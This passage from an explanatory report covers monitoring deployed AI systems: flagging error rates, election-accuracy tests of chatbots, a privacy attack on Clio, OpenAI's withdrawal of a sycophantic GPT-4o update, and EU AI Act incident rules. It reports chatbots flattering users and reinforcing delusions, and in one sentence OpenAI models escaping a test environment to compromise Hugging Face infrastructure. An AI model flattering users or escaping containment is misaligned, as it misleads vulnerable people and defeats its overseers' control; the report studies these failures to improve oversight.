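Only 12% of the flags are correct. A company that simply counted flags would report a rate of 1.13%, more than seven times the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the share of users flagged would rise only to 1.27%, and the company might not notice.

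The company can correct for known errors:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of real cases caught − false positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.011335 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.15%. But the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the company believed that rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give 0.26%, and at 1.1% it would give 0.04%.

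OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. Its announcement does not give the classifiers' error rates, so readers cannot tell how much to trust the estimates. Publishing these rates would reveal nothing about any user. To measure them, clinicians would have to read some flagged and some unflagged conversations. A random sample of unflagged users would be inefficient, since 10,000 of them in the example would include only one or two missed cases. Sampling more heavily among users who scored just below the threshold would be better.

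Hospital staff see harm that continues after a chat ends. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the cases of psychosis linked to chatbots were first episodes. This suggests whom to protect first, but it does not establish that chatbots caused the illness, because someone who is becoming psychotic may also start spending more time with a chatbot. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced such users' beliefs. That analysis covered people who were already delusional, so it cannot show how common these conversations are.

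### Following people over time

Usage logs can show that something changed but usually not why. In feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. The new models that Anthropic released at about that time may have been responsible, but different people may also have started to leave feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude more.

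A randomised trial can separate such explanations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents joint research with the MIT Media Lab, including a controlled trial that followed chatbot users over time. In a simple trial of this kind, researchers might measure how lonely 1,000 people are, then randomly assign half to a chatbot that encourages them to contact friends and half to the ordinary version. If the groups differed in loneliness three months later by more than chance would explain, the chatbot would be the likely cause.

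When participants in a randomized trial choose how much to use a chatbot, the trial cannot reliably show whether heavy use makes them lonelier. If those who used it most ended up lonelier, their loneliness might have led them to use it more. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random too.

Trials are poorly suited to detecting rare harms. With the same false-alarm rate and power as in the previous section, a trial needs about 390 people per group to detect a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations in loneliness. If a fifth of the participants drop out, it needs to start with about 490 per group. Detecting a doubling of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.30% would take about 15,600 people per group.

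Researchers also cannot ethically give people a version of a chatbot that they expect to be harmful, but they can test a safeguard. OpenAI, for example, has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. A company planning a similar feature could introduce it to a random half of its users first and survey both halves three months later.

Repeated surveys and interviews cannot establish cause as firmly, but they let people describe effects that classifiers aren't built to detect. Under the privacy terms for its interview studies, Anthropic may combine a participant's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use and compare the answers over time. People who have stopped using Claude may be hard to reach, and they may include those it served worst. Participants could also help choose which outcomes to measure. Before writing a questionnaire on loneliness, researchers could ask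 20 regular users what has changed in their lives, and might hear more about sleep or arguments at home than about loneliness.

### Testing chatbots from outside

Outsiders can ask a chatbot questions and check the answers without access to private conversations. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), a report for NPR, covers two such tests before the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results.

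A consulting firm tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the tools' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

In a test, NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates to three imaginary New York voters. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative voter. A tester who stopped after one question would have concluded that all five always refuse to recommend candidates.

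The companies replied in different ways:

- OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to produce a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.
- Anthropic pointed out that the nonprofit had used a developer interface for part of its research, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results.
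- Anthropic also said that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one September week asked whom or what to vote for, and that it had recently updated Claude's instructions.
- Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.
- Meta cited its spending on safety and security, and SpaceX did not respond.

OpenAI's objection is reasonable for the lists of candidates, which NPR had to press for. It is much weaker for voting logistics, because it is ordinary to ask when registration closes. Anthropic's 0.01% figure is useful, but outsiders cannot check it, and it covers a week that ended more than a month before election day.

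The measured error rate also depends on what testers count as an error. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states. On ordinary voters' questions in English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 12% were wrong or outdated, and the rest mostly left out something a voter would need. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and every model did worse than in English, a gap that an English-only test would have missed.

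OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in English, at 89%, while four other models scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question once, so each model gave 150 English answers. The margin of error was about 8 percentage points, which makes the four lower scores too close to rank. The researchers consulted current and former election officials on the questions, which helped make them realistic. Spanish-speaking voters could have told the researchers which mistakes had caused trouble at the polls.

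A single round of questions from a blank account also misses differences between users and changes over time. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes researchers who are still working out how to analyse such variation. Fortune (2025) reports that, for the 2024 presidential campaign, an MIT team put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers.

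A chatbot's error rate should also be compared with how people do on the same task. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students with a search engine did as well. The voting tests would be more informative if they included people looking up the same deadlines with an ordinary search.

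Outside testing can lead to improvements in chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, although restricted access to data limited its work on other chatbots. Advocacy groups can also test on behalf of people whose problems may not show up in a company's average results. In October 2026, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

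### Should companies analyse private conversations?

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, so an analysis of their conversations could expose them if it leaks private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of these conversations, and nearly all their confident answers were correct.

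Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned whether an attacker could exploit it in practice. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London examine the data from its 2026 research programme, and they could not identify any user in two weeks. The two results are compatible because Annamalai and colleagues assumed an attacker who could interfere with the data before the analysis, while the Imperial team worked with finished results. Anthropic considers such interference possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access for researchers makes such interference more likely.

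Some people want formal privacy guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the unusual cases.

People who know that software is assessing them may be less willing to confide in a chatbot, even if the system never leaks their data. Human reviewers are more intrusive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former reviewer who felt she read people's diaries for a living, and a team too small to keep up with the disturbing messages.

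The main reason to analyse conversations is that some users will not report problems themselves. A user who believes his neighbours are spying on him is unlikely to complain when a chatbot agrees. If nobody examines the conversations, the company may first hear of the harm from a hospital or a court.

This argument justifies automated analysis that shows staff only results for large groups. It justifies tracing a conversation to a person in far fewer cases, such as when a life is in immediate danger, and companies should publish the rule they use to decide. To study effects that build up over months, researchers could recruit paid volunteers who agree to have their conversations linked and can withdraw at any time. The volunteers would differ from other users, but they could explain what a conversation meant to them and help decide what to measure next.

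## Acting on what monitoring finds

An organisation that discovers a problem in a running system has to stop the harm, correct the decisions already made and decide whether to keep the system. This is much easier if staff have agreed on the steps beforehand.

### From a signal to a remedy

Suppose a disability charity tells a welfare office that its screening model keeps flagging applicants who receive money to pay a carer. The office could respond in eight steps:

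1. A clerk records the complaint, links it to the stored data on the cases concerned and tells the charity who is responsible for it.
2. Within a day, that person carries out triage: judging how serious the harm is, how many people it may affect, whether it is continuing and whether the office can undo it.
3. If applicants are losing money, the office pays them and stops using the model on similar cases, without waiting to learn the cause.
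4. Analysts keep an untouched copy of the model and its logs, then investigate. They find that a new application form, introduced in March, records carer payments as ordinary income.
5. Developers correct the fault, and caseworkers reopen the decisions it affected.
6. The office writes to everyone affected, whether or not they complained.
7. Testers check the corrected model on cases that the developers did not use when correcting it.
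8. A named official decides whether to put the model back into use, limit it or withdraw it.

After the developers have corrected the fault and the alarms have stopped, the office still has to help the people already affected. If the model wrongly flagged 240 people and nine of them complained, the correction does nothing for the other 231. The office can find them only if it stored each score and the data behind it. It should pay them what it knows it owes without waiting for them to apply, then write to explain what went wrong, what it has already put right and how to claim for further losses, such as a charge for late rent.

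The retest needs enough cases. Suppose the model must wrongly flag fewer than 5% of disabled applicants who need no investigation. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a test of 20 such applicants would still produce no wrong flags about 36% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the office needs 59 cases with no wrong flags, or 93 if it allows one wrong flag. It should also retest the model on other groups. After Amsterdam corrected its model's bias against migrants, the pilot showed a bias against women and Dutch nationals.

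An organization can realistically withdraw a system only if the work can continue without it. An office that has reassigned all the caseworkers who used to screen applications may keep a faulty model because it has no other way to screen them. To avoid this, staff could screen a small share of applications by hand every month, which would also show how often people make mistakes.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

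In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

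The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company's checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
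| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Test for sycophancy | The release process had none |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The testers' warning was vague. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the unease of a few experts against good test results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

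OpenAI's behaviour document, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for this requirement. It could simply have shown the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and compared the verdicts. The user trial was a poor substitute because people often enjoy flattery. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar problem at Anthropic, where users gave above-average ratings to conversations that put their independence at risk.

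The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came more than three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal was complete after about five.

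OpenAI reversed the update quickly, partly because it ran the model itself and could return to an earlier version. But many people had already used the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It said it would announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the effect to be small.

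The promise to take qualitative warnings seriously is the most important of these changes, but it still leaves the judgement to a company that wants to launch. A firmer rule would delay the launch when several testers report the same unease, until someone has investigated it and written down what they found.

OpenAI's account also does not mention contacting people whom the update may have encouraged in a delusion or a rash decision. Staff would have had to search private conversations to identify them. A notice in ChatGPT to everyone who had used the update would have been less intrusive and might have led some of them to reconsider advice they received that weekend.

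### Complaints from people who do not know that an AI judged them

ChatGPT's users could see the flattery on their own screens, but a welfare applicant sees only a late payment or a request for bank statements and may not know that a model was involved. A web page titled "Report a problem with our AI" will not reach most people in this position.

Suppose a fault in the model delays 200 applicants, of whom 10% know about the model, and one in five people with a grievance complains. A form for complaints about the AI would receive four complaints, while a channel that accepts any complaint about a delay would receive 40. Staff could then check the logs to see which of those 40 applicants the model had flagged. The office should therefore let people complain about what happened to them and check itself whether the model was involved.

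People also need to be told about the model, and the letter announcing an investigation is the best place to do this, since everyone affected receives one. It should say that a model helped select the application, give the main reason and name a person to call. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or support decisions about them. The requirement covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and access to public benefits.

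The complaint channel should also work by phone and in the languages applicants speak, because someone who struggled to apply online will struggle to complain online. Charities and caseworkers should be able to complain on an applicant's behalf, as they may notice a pattern that no single applicant can see. Any time limit for complaints should start on the day the person learns about the model.

Even a good complaints channel will receive more reports from people who have the time and confidence to use it. A lack of complaints from a group is therefore weak evidence that the system treats that group well, so the office still needs random audits.

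### What public incident databases can show

Public databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the separate AI Incident Database record AI failures from many organisations, and rely heavily on press reports. A team building a recruitment tool, for example, can look up how earlier tools failed and test for the same failures.

AI incident databases cannot show how common a failure is, because they do not record how often people use each system without trouble. Thirty entries about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may represent a lower rate of harm than three entries about a tool used on 3,000 patients. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the cause could be more harm, more use or more journalists covering AI.

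Journalists also favour failures that make a good story, such as a chatbot that insults a customer. The 240 welfare applicants in the earlier example would appear in a database only if somebody had noticed that their delays had a common cause.

Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps. In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to align the EU's incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible, which would make reports easier to compare. However, under the Act's article on incident reporting, the reports go to regulators, and no one is required to publish them.

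### What EU law requires after release

Under Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has the main duty to monitor it and report incidents. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Amsterdam built its own welfare model, so it would have been the provider. When a city buys a model, the supplier is the provider and the city is a deployer.

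The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risks. The provider must base this work on a written plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation.

The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Union adopted in June 2026, replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers adapt their monitoring to their organisation. The change makes sense for providers with unusual products, but regulators may find it harder to compare plans or to object when one leaves something out.

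Article 73 concerns serious incidents. These are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it finds that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also sets outer limits:

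| Type of incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before making any change to the system, even a quick correction, that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

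The deployer often learns of harm before the provider does and must tell the provider immediately. The Commission's draft guidance defines "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The draft also counts indirect harm, such as a bank refusing a loan because of a flawed AI assessment (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The Commission had not published a final version by summer 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

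These deadlines suit sudden events better than gradual discrimination. A gap between two groups may take months to become statistically clear, and a provider could delay the report by calling its figures preliminary. An alarm threshold set in advance would help, because the deadline could then run from the day the alarm goes off. Neither article requires the provider to tell the people harmed, which is another weakness.

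### When the EU duties begin

Published accounts differ on when Articles 72 and 73 take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* says both have applied since 2 August 2026 to systems covered by certain EU product laws. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says incident reporting starts later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

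The disagreement comes from the wording of the European Union's amendments, which attach the two later dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections define high-risk systems and set out what their providers and deployers must do. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading both already apply.

In practice, the later dates look right. The amended Article 111 applies the Act to a high-risk system on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. It is also hard to monitor a system's compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. But the wording can be disputed, so a cautious provider would start reporting now.

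Article 111 requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes. A city could therefore introduce a welfare model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and not have to comply for more than two and a half years.

Chatbots usually fall outside Articles 72 and 73 because most of their uses are not high-risk. Article 55 instead covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty began in August 2025, after the GPT-4o update. A provider would have to report a similar update today only if it led to harm serious enough to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and flattery alone would not meet it.

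The scope of this duty is also uncertain. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

### Who has power after launch

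Under these rules, providers and regulators decide what to do about a problem. The people affected can complain, including to a regulator under Article 85 of the Act, but they have no vote on whether the system stays in use.

Participating in a system's design rarely gives the people it affects a say after release. Of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, only three involved community members throughout. Critics argue that participation ends just when people begin to find out what a system does to them. Systems also keep changing after release. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so anyone who had approved the original model would have had no say in those changes.

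One proposed remedy is a standing board that includes affected people, sees the monitoring results and can pause the system. The clearest example of a standing body changing a system in use comes from the UK's liver allocation scheme. In 2023, after a discussion by the scheme's monitoring committee, staff removed from the score the factor for whether a patient was in hospital. Patients do not control the committee, which had years of outcome data to work with. A board of residents would also need such data.

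Amsterdam's Participation Council consisted mainly of people closer to the system's effects, and it had less power. It won changes to the model's design but could not end the project. It is much harder to find a board of affected people that has used a formal veto to stop a system already in use. Mushkani and colleagues recommend such vetoes, but their workshops did not test one.

A second remedy is to give a community control over its data and over updates. A community that supplied recordings for a speech model could license them for one version and require the developer to ask again before training the next. This would give the community bargaining power after launch. It would have less if the developer could find similar data elsewhere, and its recordings would be hard to remove from a model already trained on them. Relevant projects in Malawi and the Philippines are still at an early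 stage, so they cannot yet show whether a community's control would survive a serious disagreement with a developer.

An approval can also have an expiry date. A city council could authorise a welfare model for 12 months, after which the approval lapses unless the council votes to renew it. This differs from a yearly review, such as the one the Mayo Clinic requires for its radiology algorithms, because the system stops if nobody acts. Officials who want to keep it have to produce the evidence, including error rates by group, the results of complaints and a comparison with caseworkers.

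Renewal can become a formality if the council sees only a favourable summary, so the board or an auditor should comment on the evidence first. An expiry date is also dangerous for a system that people depend on. If the rules for allocating livers lapsed because a committee missed a meeting, patients could die. For such systems, the vote should be held well before the expiry date, with a tested fallback ready.

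### Slowness and cost

A board that meets monthly would have been too slow to handle the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed in five days, and requiring its approval for the reversal would have prolonged the harm. It is better to let staff pause a system or restore an earlier version immediately, and to require the board's agreement before the problematic version returns. This works well where a pause does little damage, such as when caseworkers can take over the work of a welfare model.

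Routine updates raise a similar problem, since requiring the board to approve every correction would delay useful ones. The office could run each new version on last month's applications and compare its decisions with the old version's. If the new version changed fewer than 1% of decisions overall and in every group, staff could release it and tell the board afterwards. Larger changes would wait for a board vote.

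The cost depends heavily on the setting. In a European city, paying 12 members €25 an hour for ten three-hour meetings a year would cost €9,000. Interpreters, travel and an analyst to prepare the figures would add much more, but the total could still be small compared with the €500,000 that Amsterdam spent on its model. In Malawi, such meetings can cost more than a typical AI development budget. A small project there would need a funder willing to pay for participation for as long as the system runs, and most grants end much sooner.
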